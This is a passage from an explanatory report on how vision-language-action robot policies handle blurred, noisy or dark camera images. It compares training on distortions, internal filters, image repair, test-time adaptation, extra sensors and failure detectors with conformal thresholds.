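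Vision-language models, which many robots already run, are unreliable judges of whether a picture is good enough. *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that they often miss blur, noise or compression and may rate the same picture differently when asked again. Better alignment of the image encoder raised their accuracy at naming distortions from 15 to 84 per cent, so training can correct much of this. In *DistortBench* (2026), models that answered without a reasoning stage were worst at identifying moderate distortions, at levels 2 and 3. A robot most needs help with these, because it is unclear whether the image is still usable.

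To build a usable filter, a robot maker would have to run the robot's own policy with images of varying quality and record which attempts succeeded. The maker could then train a no-reference score to predict success from all the camera images, the task and the stage of the movement. The score would have to give more weight to damage near the target than to damage in the background, and be ready before the arm moves.

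The maker would also have to choose a threshold and measure how often the filter accepts unusable images and rejects usable ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 images are unusable, and the filter rejects 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the usable ones. It would reject 45 unusable images and 95 usable ones, so about two thirds of its rejections would be wrong. If the robot stopped each time the filter rejected an image, its owner might soon switch the filter off.

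Li and colleagues acknowledge that their 1,500 physical trials are too few to serve as quality labels. At the pace of the BMW pilot, a factory robot handles that many parts in about 21 hours. A robot already in regular work could therefore collect enough attempts, but most of its images would be undistorted, and someone would still have to dim the lights or smear the lens to produce examples of failure for training the filter.

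## Which remedies keep robots working on distorted images?

Training a policy on distorted images restores much of the success it would otherwise lose to the same types of distortion. Engineers can also put a filter inside the model, repair each picture before the policy receives it, or adjust the policy while it works. All of these methods depend on what the picture still contains, so if it lacks a detail the task requires, the robot needs a better picture or another sensor.

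### Training on disturbed images

A developer can distort training images and keep the demonstrator's action as the correct answer, so that the policy learns to make the same movement for a noisy picture of a cup as for a clean one. Choosing which distortions to train on is harder, because most of the training can go to easy ones.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, automated this decision for π0 and OpenVLA, using the 17 disturbances mentioned earlier. At each training step, their program scores every type of input disturbance and practises the one with the highest score:

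scoreᵢ = rᵢ + α·√(ln n / nᵢ)

Here rᵢ measures how much disturbance i has recently raised the policy's training error, n is the number of steps so far, nᵢ is how often the program has used disturbance i, and α is a constant, set to 1. Suppose that after 100 steps the program has used noise 50 times, with r = 0.5, and image rotation 5 times, with r = 0.1. Noise scores 0.5 + 0.30 = 0.80 and rotation scores 0.1 + 0.96 = 1.06. The program picks rotation, because five tries are too few to conclude that it is harmless. Rotation's bonus, the second term in its score, shrinks as the program uses it more, so the program returns to noise if rotation keeps causing little error.

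RobustVLA also trains the policy on worst-case errors in both images and actions. It searches for the image change of up to 8 brightness levels (out of 255) per pixel that raises the error most, and for small errors in the demonstrated actions that do the same.

The table shows success rates on LIBERO in per cent for π0, for π0 trained on randomly chosen input disturbances, and for RobustVLA without and with the automatic choice:

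| Disturbance | π0 | Random disturbances | RobustVLA, no automatic choice | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 84.3 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Motion blur | 93.7 | 88.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Colour changes | 61.7 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Rotated image | 73.3 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 94.4 |
| Shifted image | 74.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 92.7 |
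| Lighting | 94.3 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 95.6 |

Averaged over the six camera disturbances (all rows except the first and last), success rose from 63 to 90 per cent. Random disturbances raised it only to 70 per cent and lowered success in other conditions, for example from 93.1 to 80.8 per cent with irrelevant objects on the table. Over all 17 disturbances, RobustVLA averaged 76.6 per cent, compared with 62.6 for π0 and 69.3 for the version without the automatic choice. Training on poorly chosen distortions can therefore make a policy worse, and the choice of distortions accounts for much of the gain.

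The test mostly used types of image disturbance included in the policy's training, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones. For pushes against the arm, which were not in the training, success rose only from 37.1 to 40.8 per cent. The "motion blur" was also very weak, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, and π0 already handled it. The table is therefore no evidence that this training would help with the strongest blur in Fu and colleagues' tests, which reduced VLA-Adapter's success on LIBERO's long tasks to zero.

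Fu and colleagues object to this approach, arguing that nobody can simulate every combination of real faults and that a policy may memorise particular noise patterns. A driving study gives some evidence that the benefit extends to distortions not seen in training. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) trained a driving model on distorted images and scored its planned routes on a scale to 100. The model scored 91.3 on clean images, 90.8 on average over the five main distortions and 89.7 over seven that were not in its training. Distorted training images improved robustness only when the developers also let the model's visual features change during training. Many developers freeze a VLA's image encoder to preserve what it learned earlier, and this result suggests that they may lose much of the benefit. But the largest improvements over the ordinary model were only about one point, and results for planned routes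 may not apply to grasping.

Guo and colleagues also tested RobustVLA on a physical FR5 arm with one external camera and one wrist camera. After 25 demonstrations per task, every policy completed all four tasks when nothing was disturbed. The researchers then added a neon light and clutter, disturbed the motors, garbled the spoken instructions and distorted the images in software. Under these conditions, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. More demonstrations narrowed the gap. On one task, increasing them from 25 to 100 raised π0's success rate from 37.5 to 65.0 per cent and RobustVLA's from 92.5 to 95.0. These figures combine several kinds of disturbance, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better handling of images.

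Almost all of the extra computing RobustVLA requires is in training, where searching for worst cases takes more time and memory. In use, it needs about 11 seconds of computing per attempt, about the same as π0.

### A filter inside the model

StableVLA avoids having to choose distortions by changing the projector between the image encoder and the language model. Fu and colleagues call the new part the IB-Adapter, after the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping what a task needs and discarding the rest.

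The numbers in the same position on every patch's list of features form a channel, which may respond to edges, say, or to a certain colour. Fu and colleagues assume that channels describing an object vary together across the picture, while noise varies independently. The adapter works on groups of channels in four steps:

1. It takes the features X and computes a second version Q = XW, where W contains learned weights.
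2. It multiplies the two versions to get G = QᵀX, a table of how strongly each channel varies with every other channel across all patches.
3. It converts each entry to a gate between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function: A = σ(τG), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and τ is a learned number.
4. It passes the features through a small network to get V, and outputs VA.

Suppose a cup covers the middle two of four patches. The first channel has the values (0, 3, 3, 0) across these patches, the second has (0, 2, 2, 0), and a third, noisy channel has (1, −1, 1, −1). If W leaves the features unchanged, the entry for the first and second channels is 3×2 + 3×2 = 12, and the entry for the first and third is −3 + 3 = 0. With τ = 0.25, the gate is 0.95 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

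Fu and colleagues say the gate should be near zero for unrelated noise, but their formula for the adapter gives 0.5. The formula omits a threshold, included in their derivation, that would lower this value. Training may compensate through the other weights. Because of this mismatch, the evidence that the filter works is stronger than the explanation of why it works.

Filtering also removes fine detail, which can look much like noise. StableVLA therefore keeps an ordinary projector (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron) alongside the filter and adds the two outputs:

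Z = MLP(X) + tanh(λ)·IB-Adapter(X)

With the published setting of λ = 0.3, the filtered features have a weight of about 0.29. The formula does not remove noise from the unfiltered features, so the policy has to learn to rely on the filtered ones. To encourage this, the developers randomly switch off the ordinary path during training, with a probability of 0.3 or 0.4 for most tasks. They set the probability to zero for LIBERO's long tasks, which need more precision. A robot maker would have to find the right probability for each kind of work.

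Tests without the ordinary path show how much detail the filter removes. In CALVIN, the combined version completed an average of 4.17 of the five tasks with clean images and 2.13 with distorted ones, while the filter alone completed 1.64 and 1.44. Distortion lowered the filter's score only slightly, but that score was already low on clean images. On LIBERO, the filter alone did almost as well as the combination on distorted images, with 76.0 per cent success against 79.1.

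The combined version works about as well on clean images as the ordinary projector. Averaged over LIBERO's four suites, StableVLA succeeded in 96.7 per cent of clean attempts, compared with 96.2 per cent for VLA-Adapter, which has the ordinary projector. StableVLA's training included none of the test distortions, although, like VLA-Adapter's, it did include mild cropping and colour changes. StableVLA adds fewer than 10 million parameters, but developers have to train the new projector before they fine-tune the robot's policy, so they can't attach it to a finished VLA.

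StableVLA helps much less with severe blur than with speckle noise. On long tasks at severity level 5, it raised success under speckle noise from 28.2 to 71.8 per cent, but only from zero to 2.8 per cent under Gaussian blur and from zero to 1.0 per cent under motion blur. Blur changes neighbouring patches together, so the damaged features probably still vary together and the gates have little to separate. StableVLA also outperformed VLA-Adapter on the physical robot, which suggests that the filter helps outside simulation too. CARROT, the colour-equivariant policy from the locked-exposure test, also gains robustness from its structure, but only against changes in brightness.

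### Repairing the picture

A robot's owner may be unable to retrain its policy. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues therefore leave the policy unchanged and add a separate network, the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), that repairs damaged images before they reach the policy.

They trained CRT on pairs of clean and damaged pictures. To get the clean ones, they ran a VLA in simulation and kept one successful attempt for each of LIBERO's 10 long tasks and each of the 50 tasks in Meta-World, another simulator. They then damaged every frame in software, which gave 48,660 pairs. CRT learned to minimise:

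L = 10·L₁ + 1·L_SSIM + 0.05·L_adv

L₁ is the average absolute difference between repaired and clean pixels. L_SSIM penalises differences in local structure, using the SSIM score described earlier. L_adv comes from a second network trained to distinguish repaired pictures from clean ones, and this loss pushes CRT towards sharp, realistic results.

The table gives success rates in per cent without and with CRT:

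| Image | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 → 89 | 43 → 33 | 58 → 47 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 → 89 | 16 → 11 | 33 → 41 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 → 79 | 13 → 4 | 28 → 35 |
| Black lines over 50% | 2 → 87 | 0 → 3 | 21 → 32 |
| Black lines over 20% | 62 → 89 | 1 → 15 | 20 → 41 |
| Water drops | 68 → 87 | 11 → 15 | 40 → 43 |

CRT restored almost all of the success that π0.5 lost to black lines. Thin lines leave good pixels on either side, so a network can reconstruct much of what they hide. CRT often lowered success for SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA. Success on clean images fell by 10 or 11 points, and on LIBERO the results under noise and the black square also got worse. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest that small models are more sensitive to the slight changes that repair introduces. They also list π0.5's result under noise as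 a recovery, although success fell from 87 to 79 per cent.

Repairing an image can put an object in the wrong place. The black square removes the centre of the picture, so CRT has to fill the gap from the surroundings and from what it learned in training. Suppose that a cup behind the square stood on the left in 60 per cent of similar training pictures and on the right in 40 per cent. To minimise the average absolute error, a network should give each pixel its median value, which is the colour of the cup on the left and the colour of the table on the right. It would therefore paint a complete cup on the left every time and be wrong in 40 per cent of cases. The second network adds to the problem by penalising a faint cup as unrealistic, even though the faintness would reflect the uncertainty about its position.

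A policy cannot distinguish a real cup from one that a repair network has wrongly filled in, and may reach for the false cup with no sign of trouble. CRT's success with the black square is weak evidence against this risk, because CRT had trained on a successful attempt at every task in the test. A kitchen where people move the cups would be a much harder test. For safety, a repair network should also mark which parts of the picture it has filled in.

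CRT takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per picture, during which a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 5 to 25 millimetres. It uses about 1 gigabyte of graphics memory. CRT needs less computing than BYOVLA, an earlier method that uses large outside models to find and repaint parts of the picture that might mislead a policy. In tests by Guo and colleagues, BYOVLA took roughly nine minutes of computing per attempt, about 50 times as long as RobustVLA, and raised π0's average success over all 17 disturbances by only 1.4 points.

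CRT was tested only in simulation, on the same five kinds of damage it was trained on. It may fail on other kinds, such as scratches or lens flare. Its developers propose running it only when the robot detects a fault, which would protect performance on clean images if the detection is reliable.

### Adapting during the task

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model while it is in use, without new labelled data. For a robot, the difficulty is finding out what the right movement would have been. Lee and colleagues' method, SALT (Self-supervised Adaptation from Leftover Trajectories), takes this movement from the robot's own earlier plan, using the part of the last action chunk that the robot has not yet carried out.

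In simulation, SmolVLA predicts 50 actions at a time and the arm executes the first 8. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup to a shelf when the pictures become blurred. One replanning step then works as follows:

1. From the last clean image, the policy has predicted actions 1 to 50. The arm has executed actions 1 to 8, so 42 remain.
2. From the first blurred image, the policy predicts a provisional new chunk. Its first 42 actions cover the same moments as the 42 old ones.
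3. A program called the gate compares the image features with those from the previous replanning step. If they have changed more than they did in undistorted trial runs, the gate switches adaptation on for the rest of the attempt.
4. SALT adjusts the policy in five small steps so that, given the blurred image, it predicts actions closer to the 42 old ones.
5. The adjusted policy predicts the chunk again from the same image. The arm executes the first 8 actions, and the other 42 become the target for the next replanning step.

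If the old plan moves the hand 10 millimetres to the left and the provisional one moves it only 2, the adjustment pulls the policy towards the 10-millimetre movement. SALT changes 2,560 scaling factors in SmolVLA, each by at most about 16 per cent, and resets them after every attempt. The adjusted policy can continue from new images, whereas finishing the old plan would be easier but would leave the robot without actions after 42 steps.

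Lee and colleagues checked how good a target the old plan is by comparing it, when a distortion began, with the plan the policy would have predicted from a clean image at that moment. The old plan's median distance from that prediction was 0.64, about half the 1.29 for the plan from the distorted image.

They then tested SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO's long tasks. Each distortion began between 30 and 70 per cent of the way through the task, affected both cameras and lasted until the end. These are the success rates in per cent, based on 200 attempts per condition:

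| Image | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with SALT | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.5 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Motion blur | 63.0 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Zoom blur | 29.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 63.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.5 | 58.5 | 40.0 | 54.0 |
| Fog | 46.0 | 54.0 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Average of the five | 43.9 | 53.2 | 58.7 | 66.0 |

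The gains are largest for the distortions that did the most harm. SmolVLA would have reached 56.9 per cent with a perfect target, which is the policy's own prediction from the clean image. SALT therefore achieved about 70 per cent of the improvement available to this kind of update. A version that learned from its own predictions from distorted images did slightly worse than no adaptation, so the method depends on the old plan.

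This dependence is also SALT's main weakness. When the distortion was present from the first image, SmolVLA succeeded in 32.5 per cent of attempts without SALT and 32.9 per cent with it. Grease that has built up over months is present from the first image of every task, so SALT would barely help.

The policy can also make a bad plan from a clean image. If it had misjudged the cup's position before the blur began, SALT would teach it to repeat the mistake. If someone moved the cup after the last clean image, SALT would pull the policy towards the old position even if the blurred picture still showed the new one. Later targets come from the adjusted policy, so an early error can persist across replanning steps. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that SALT cannot correct for moved objects or changed goals. In their tests, using a plan from another attempt as the target did not help, and scrambling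 the order of the old actions lowered success slightly below the level without adaptation.

The gate mistakenly switched on in about a quarter of SmolVLA's clean attempts, which did little harm to success, and it missed most of the motion blur and fog with GR00T N1.7. It can also miss a distortion that develops gradually. Adapting at every replanning step solved that problem and raised SmolVLA's success under gradual distortion from 37.6 to 46.0 per cent, but it made replanning about four times slower on average. A single update increases SmolVLA's replanning time from 135 to 559 milliseconds on a powerful data-centre processor, and the robot waits during this time. A processor small enough to fit inside a robot would probably take longer.

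Lee and colleagues tested SALT on a physical SO-101 arm, using three tasks under software blur, software fog, darkness and a mesh over the overhead camera, with 20 attempts for each combination. With SALT, average task progress rose from 0.49 to 0.61, and complete successes rose from 21 of 240 attempts (9 per cent) to 47 (20 per cent). The rise in successes is more than chance would explain, but SALT recovered only part of the loss, since the same policy completed 30 of 60 attempts with clean images. With the lights off, the arm put a block in a drawer and closed it in 9 of 20 attempts without SALT and 14 with it, compared with 10 in normal light. This suggests that SALT does more than offset distortion, although with 20 attempts the difference could also be luck.

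### Better pictures

The simplest remedy is to keep the camera's settings the same as they were during training. Cowling warns that settings can reset without notice when someone reconnects a camera, and advises against correcting even an apparent mistake, such as a flicker filter set to the wrong mains frequency. The policy learned from images taken with that setting, so changing it would itself cause a distribution shift. An owner who wants better settings should change them before collecting the demonstrations.

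A robot can also carry its own light. In *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk*, Turkar, Kim and Dantu (2025) put a 50-watt LED on a four-legged Spot robot and sent it through a dark culvert 66 metres long. Their program, NightHawk, tries combinations of lamp power and exposure time, scores the pictures by how many reliable landmarks they contain, and keeps the best combination. The robot could follow a landmark for an average of 2.3 frames with automatic exposure and no lamp, 4.7 with the lamp at full power, and 6.9 with NightHawk. NightHawk also needed about half the exposure time that the camera used without a lamp, which halves motion blur.

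The light did worse at full power partly because the wet walls reflected it and gave the pictures a green tint. Full power would also have used a third of the robot's 150-watt power output. NightHawk takes at least 20 seconds to find its settings, and the robot may have to stop while it does. Turkar and colleagues measured landmarks but not task completion. For an arm at a fixed table, a lamp that stays on during both training and use would be simpler and avoid the delay.

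No light setting removes water from a lens. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) blew compressed air across a camera on a research car, using parts costing less than 100 euros. A program detected a pedestrian in every frame in dry weather, in 8.3 per cent of frames in rain, and in 41.6 per cent in rain with the air on. This is a large improvement, but the program still missed the pedestrian in more than half the frames. Each figure comes from 100 seconds of video, and the rain may have varied between recordings. Air is also unlikely to remove grease, which is the more common problem in a kitchen.

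A second camera helps if the fault affects only one of them. Lee and colleagues found that SmolVLA succeeded in 43.9 per cent of attempts when both cameras' images were distorted, and in 54.0 per cent when the wrist camera's images stayed clean. The clean camera helped about as much as SALT, and combining the two raised success to 60.4 per cent. Lee and colleagues also point out that LIBERO-Plus distorts only the fixed camera's images. Two-camera models' high scores on its blur and fog tests therefore measure performance with one faulty camera. Steam or darkness, which can affect both cameras, would probably do more harm.

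### Sensors that work differently

An event camera avoids most motion blur because it has no exposure time. Each pixel works independently and outputs an event only when its brightness changes. The event records the pixel's position, the time to within microseconds, and whether the pixel got brighter or darker. Event cameras also handle a much wider range of light than conventional cameras.

Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *E-VLA*, mounted an event camera on the wrist of a low-cost arm. The camera also records ordinary images, so they could compare a policy with and without events. Because a VLA takes images as input, they combined the most recent events into an image. They used a fixed number of events because a fixed time window would capture too few when the arm moved slowly and produce a smeared image when it moved fast. They either drew the events over the ordinary image or used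 a small extra network of 13 million parameters to add event features inside the image encoder.

At 20 lux, the policy that used only ordinary images never completed a pick-and-place task. Drawing the events on the images raised success to 60 per cent, and the extra network raised it to 90 per cent. Under extreme motion blur, equivalent to a one-second exposure, success rose from zero to between 20 and 25 per cent.

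The comparison in the dark puts the ordinary camera at a disadvantage, because Zhai and colleagues fixed its gain and normally used an exposure of 10 milliseconds. Cowling's arm, with automatic exposure, worked about as well at 45 lux as in normal light. A webcam with different settings might therefore achieve part of the improvement seen at 20 lux.

*Event-VLA* (2026) compared policies on a Franka arm that also had a wrist camera and an external camera. Each policy made 40 attempts in each light:

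| Policy | Normal light | Low light | Near-darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 75.0% | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70.0% | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| Event-VLA | 72.5% | 70.0% | 52.5% |

Chance could explain Event-VLA's lead in low light, but not in near-darkness. It did about as well as the others in normal light, so the extra sensor did no obvious harm there. Event cameras cost far more than webcams, and they record almost nothing when both the camera and the scene are still. Mounting the camera on the robot's wrist avoids this last problem only while the wrist is moving.

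Depth cameras measure distance, often with their own infrared light. In the locked-exposure test, dim light did not affect the policy that used depth alone, but it did affect the policy that used both depth and colour. Adding a sensor therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will rely on the right one. Many depth cameras also measure glass and shiny metal poorly.

Lidar works in the dark, but fog and rain scatter its laser light. Radar penetrates both and can detect a car ahead, though its picture is usually too coarse to guide a robot's fingers around a cup. Thermal cameras distinguish objects by temperature, so a person or a hot pan stands out, but a mug and a table at room temperature are hard to tell apart. Radar and lidar are more useful for vehicles, which mainly need to avoid obstacles, and manufacturers disagree about whether cameras alone are enough.

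### Choosing a remedy

The success rates above do not rank the remedies, because the researchers used different policies, tasks and strengths of distortion. They can still show what each remedy has proved so far:

| Remedy | Distortions absent from training | Effect on clean success | Added delay in use | Tests on a physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustVLA | Little evidence | 96.0 → 95.5% | Almost none | Four tasks, several kinds of disturbance |
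| IB-Adapter | Helps with noise, much less with severe blur | 96.2 → 96.7% | Probably small | Four tasks, with software and physical distortion |
| CRT | Not tested | From −1 to −11 points | 10–50 ms per picture | None |
| SALT | Helps if they begin during the task | From −1 to +0.5 points | About 0.4–0.6 s per update | Three tasks, with software and physical distortion |
| Event camera | Helps in darkness and with motion blur | No clear change | Not reported | Several tasks, in low light and near-darkness |

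If a robot's maker knows which faults to expect, training on them makes the most sense because it adds almost no delay in use. The IB-Adapter is more attractive when the faults are unknown and the maker is training a model anyway. SALT suits sudden changes, such as a lamp failing halfway through a task, if a pause is acceptable. Image repair is the hardest to justify around people, because it has not been tested on hardware and can hide missing information behind a convincing picture.

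Some of these remedies should work together. A robot whose policy was trained on disturbed images could also have a second camera and a lamp, and SALT could start from a more robust policy. The gains may overlap, though, since training and adaptation partly correct the same errors. SALT's advantage was 6.4 points with a clean wrist camera and 9.3 points when both cameras were distorted.

Wiping a greasy lens with a cloth is easier than using any of these methods and restores the original picture, but someone has to notice the grease first.

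## How can a robot notice that it sees too poorly to act?

Software can look for signs of trouble in the camera image, the policy's internal features, the movements the policy predicts and the robot's progress on its task. Such detectors catch many failures, but researchers have seldom tested them on distorted images, and false alarms often become more common when conditions change. A robot also needs a safe behaviour to switch to after an alarm, and some protection for people if the detector misses a failure.

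### Unusual images and unfamiliar features

The simplest check compares an image's brightness, contrast and sharpness with their usual range in the training images. If x is the sharpness of the current image, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation in training, the program calculates z = (x − μ)/σ. With μ = 100 and σ = 15, a smeared image with a sharpness of 40 gives z = −4, far outside the normal range. This check is fast, works before the arm moves and hints at the cause. Two successive images that match in every pixel, including the noise, suggest that the camera feed has frozen.

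Unusual image statistics are a poor measure of danger. Strong changes in brightness did not measurably harm π0.5 in simulation, so a brightness alarm would have stopped it unnecessarily. A smear that covers only the cup barely changes the average of the whole image, so the alarm could miss it. A quality score fitted to the policy would be more relevant, but it would also need a threshold.

Detectors that compare internal features can also raise an alarm when a scene is unfamiliar but the robot can still do the task. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), Agia, Sinha and colleagues compared their new failure detector, Sentinel, with three detectors that measured how far image features were from those of earlier successful attempts. In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close a box that differed in size from those in the demonstrations. The three feature detectors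 raised an alarm in every attempt, including the many in which the robots closed the box.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on both failures and successes. The network takes features from the last layer of a vision-language-action model (VLA) and outputs a failure score. In simulation, the better version had an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks that were not in its training. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each prediction takes less than a millisecond. *SAFE* also reports tests on 13 physical tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures each, but these varied the task and not the image quality.

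### Inconsistent movements and lack of progress

Successive action chunks overlap, so a detector can compare their predictions for the same moment. If one chunk moves the hand 10 millimetres to the left and the next moves it 10 millimetres to the right, something may be wrong. A single disagreement can be harmless, because there may be two good ways around an obstacle. Sentinel therefore samples many chunks at each step, measures the distance D between the old and new sets of predictions, and adds up the distances:

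η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

The alarm sounds when η exceeds a threshold. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much several versions of a policy differ on the same image. They report an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods.

A policy can also be consistently wrong. For example, a smear on the lens may cause the same error in every prediction. In simulated tests where most failures were consistent errors, Sentinel's comparison of chunks caught only 44 per cent of the failures.

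Sentinel therefore also sends video of the attempt to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making enough progress in the time allowed. With both checks, it caught 93 per cent of failures, while false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, too long to prevent a spill, and it depends on the same cameras as the policy. Joint sensors can provide a simpler check without images. For example, if they show that the gripper has closed completely, it isn't holding a cup.

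### How well the detectors work

On a physical robot that had to push a chair, Sentinel detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful attempts. Its alarms came after 9.6 seconds on average. Agia and colleagues describe Sentinel as a way to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

A timer would have done almost as well, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, show. Successful attempts usually end when the task is done, while failures continue to the time limit. If every success takes less than 20 seconds and every failure lasts 30, an alarm at 21 seconds separates them perfectly without a camera. On the chair recordings, a timer reached a balanced accuracy of 90 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the vision-language model. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm.)

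*EgoOddball* also reports that, in one test of 1,248 simulated attempts, a detector that used images as well as the robot's state and movements had an AUROC only 0.0035 higher than one without images. This doesn't make images useless, because the movements already reflect what the policy's cameras recorded. But since a detector can score almost as well without images, a high score is weak evidence that it can recognise a bad picture.

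*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that learns only from successful attempts. Its best version uses camera features and the robot's joint and gripper readings to estimate how unlikely the current situation is. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on hardware, though these figures are slightly optimistic because they use the best score in each setting. Most alarms came before a successful attempt would have ended. One simulated test raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through, as if someone had bumped it, but this changed the view without blurring the image or adding noise.

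These figures don't measure how often an alarm comes early enough to help. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts only alarms raised no later than the robot's first obvious mistake. An AI model identified that moment from video, so the timing is approximate. The paper's detector, VLA-TuG, uses the internal features of π0.5 or GR00T N1.7. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent, it caught 48 per cent of failures in time on familiar physical tasks and 26 per cent on a new one. Random alarms would catch roughly 20 per cent or less. VLA-TuG was the best of the detectors compared on the physical robot, so early warning on new tasks remains weak.

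*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tests the effect of image distortion most directly. Covering part of the simulated image with a black rectangle reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57 to 17 per cent. Within the failed attempts, a simple detector that read OpenVLA's internal features distinguished the last steps before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.97. Disagreement between predicted movements did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. When the images were shifted instead of covered, the feature detector's AUROC fell to 0.69.

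Even the 0.97 is optimistic, because Mahato and Ren trained and tested the detector on the same tasks and starting positions. The detector also gave 3.3 warnings per attempt with clean images, though some may have been justified, since OpenVLA often failed with those images too. It is hard to explain why 100 attempts with changed colours led to no failures, while clean images led to 43.

### Setting a threshold with conformal calibration

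Part of the reason for so many warnings is that Mahato and Ren set the threshold for single steps, at a score that 5 per cent of the steps with clean images exceeded. With 20 independent checks per task, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per check would interrupt 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, of good attempts. Conformal calibration limits the rate for whole attempts instead. In its simplest form it works as follows:

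1. The developers finish training the policy and the detector, then record n new successful attempts in normal conditions.
2. They note the highest failure score in each attempt.
3. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
4. They set the threshold to the score at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In use, the alarm sounds as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

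With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the robot then makes another successful attempt in the same conditions, that attempt's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent. With only ten recorded attempts, the number in Sentinel's chair test, the chance is 1 in 11, or 9 per cent, even if the threshold is set at the highest recorded score.

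Failure scores often rise and fall with the stage of the task, so *SAFE* and FAIL-Detect use a threshold that changes over time. At each moment, this threshold equals the average score of successful attempts plus a margin. The margins are wide enough that a normal attempt stays below the threshold throughout with probability 1 − α.

This guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrate on failed attempts, to find a threshold that keeps false alarms below one limit and timely detections above another. In 4 to 7 of their 14 simulated runs, depending on the limits, they could not certify any threshold for both. A robot maker would at least learn this before putting the robot to work.

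The guarantee also holds only if new attempts resemble the recorded ones. Suppose the highest scores of successful attempts are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.95. If dim light adds 0.2 to every score without harming the robot's work, every successful attempt that would have scored above 0.75 triggers an alarm, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 25 per cent. If a distortion instead lowers the scores of failing attempts, the detector misses more of them, and this cannot be seen from the calibration.

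Xu and colleagues saw the rise in false alarms on a physical robot. When they crumpled the towel the robot was to fold, or gave it a towel of a new colour for wiping up a spill, thresholds based on normal runs sometimes flagged nearly all successful attempts. In tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, certified thresholds kept false alarms within the limit on new tasks in 40 to 86 per cent of runs, compared with at most 21 per cent for the usual methods.

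One remedy is to include disturbed attempts in the calibration. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) included attempts with extra objects and reworded instructions in both the calibration and the training of the detector. On a physical robot running π0, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But an alarm that always sounded would have scored 0.73, because most attempts failed. With π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 of a constant alarm. The simulated tests used LIBERO-Plus, but the main results do not show the detector's performance on blurred images separately.

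Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. Calibrating on a mixture also hides differences within it. If a tenth of the recorded attempts were made with a greasy lens, an overall false-alarm rate of 5 per cent could mean that the alarm interrupts half of the good attempts made with a greasy lens and none of the others.

### What the error rates mean in use

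Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and would fail at 20 of them. Its detector catches 90 per cent of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent:

- It catches 18 of the 20 failures and misses 2.
- It interrupts 49 of the 980 good attempts (980 × 0.05).

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27 per cent, are real. At the pace of the BMW pilot, there would be a needless stop about every 17 minutes. If each alarm takes a minute of a worker's time, the detector saves time only if preventing a failure saves more than about 3.7 minutes (67/18). That is likely when the robot would have broken a glass, but not when it would have dropped a sock.

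The share of real alarms depends on how common failures are. Podolinsky and colleagues give the formula, where p is the share of attempts that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

share of real alarms = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

If a dirty lens raised the failure rate from 2 to 30 per cent and the detector's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 89 per cent of alarms would correspond to real failures. Several alarms in a row are therefore better evidence of a camera problem than a single one.

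### What to do after an alarm

*SAFE* suggests that the robot could stop, backtrack or ask for help. The best response depends on what is wrong:

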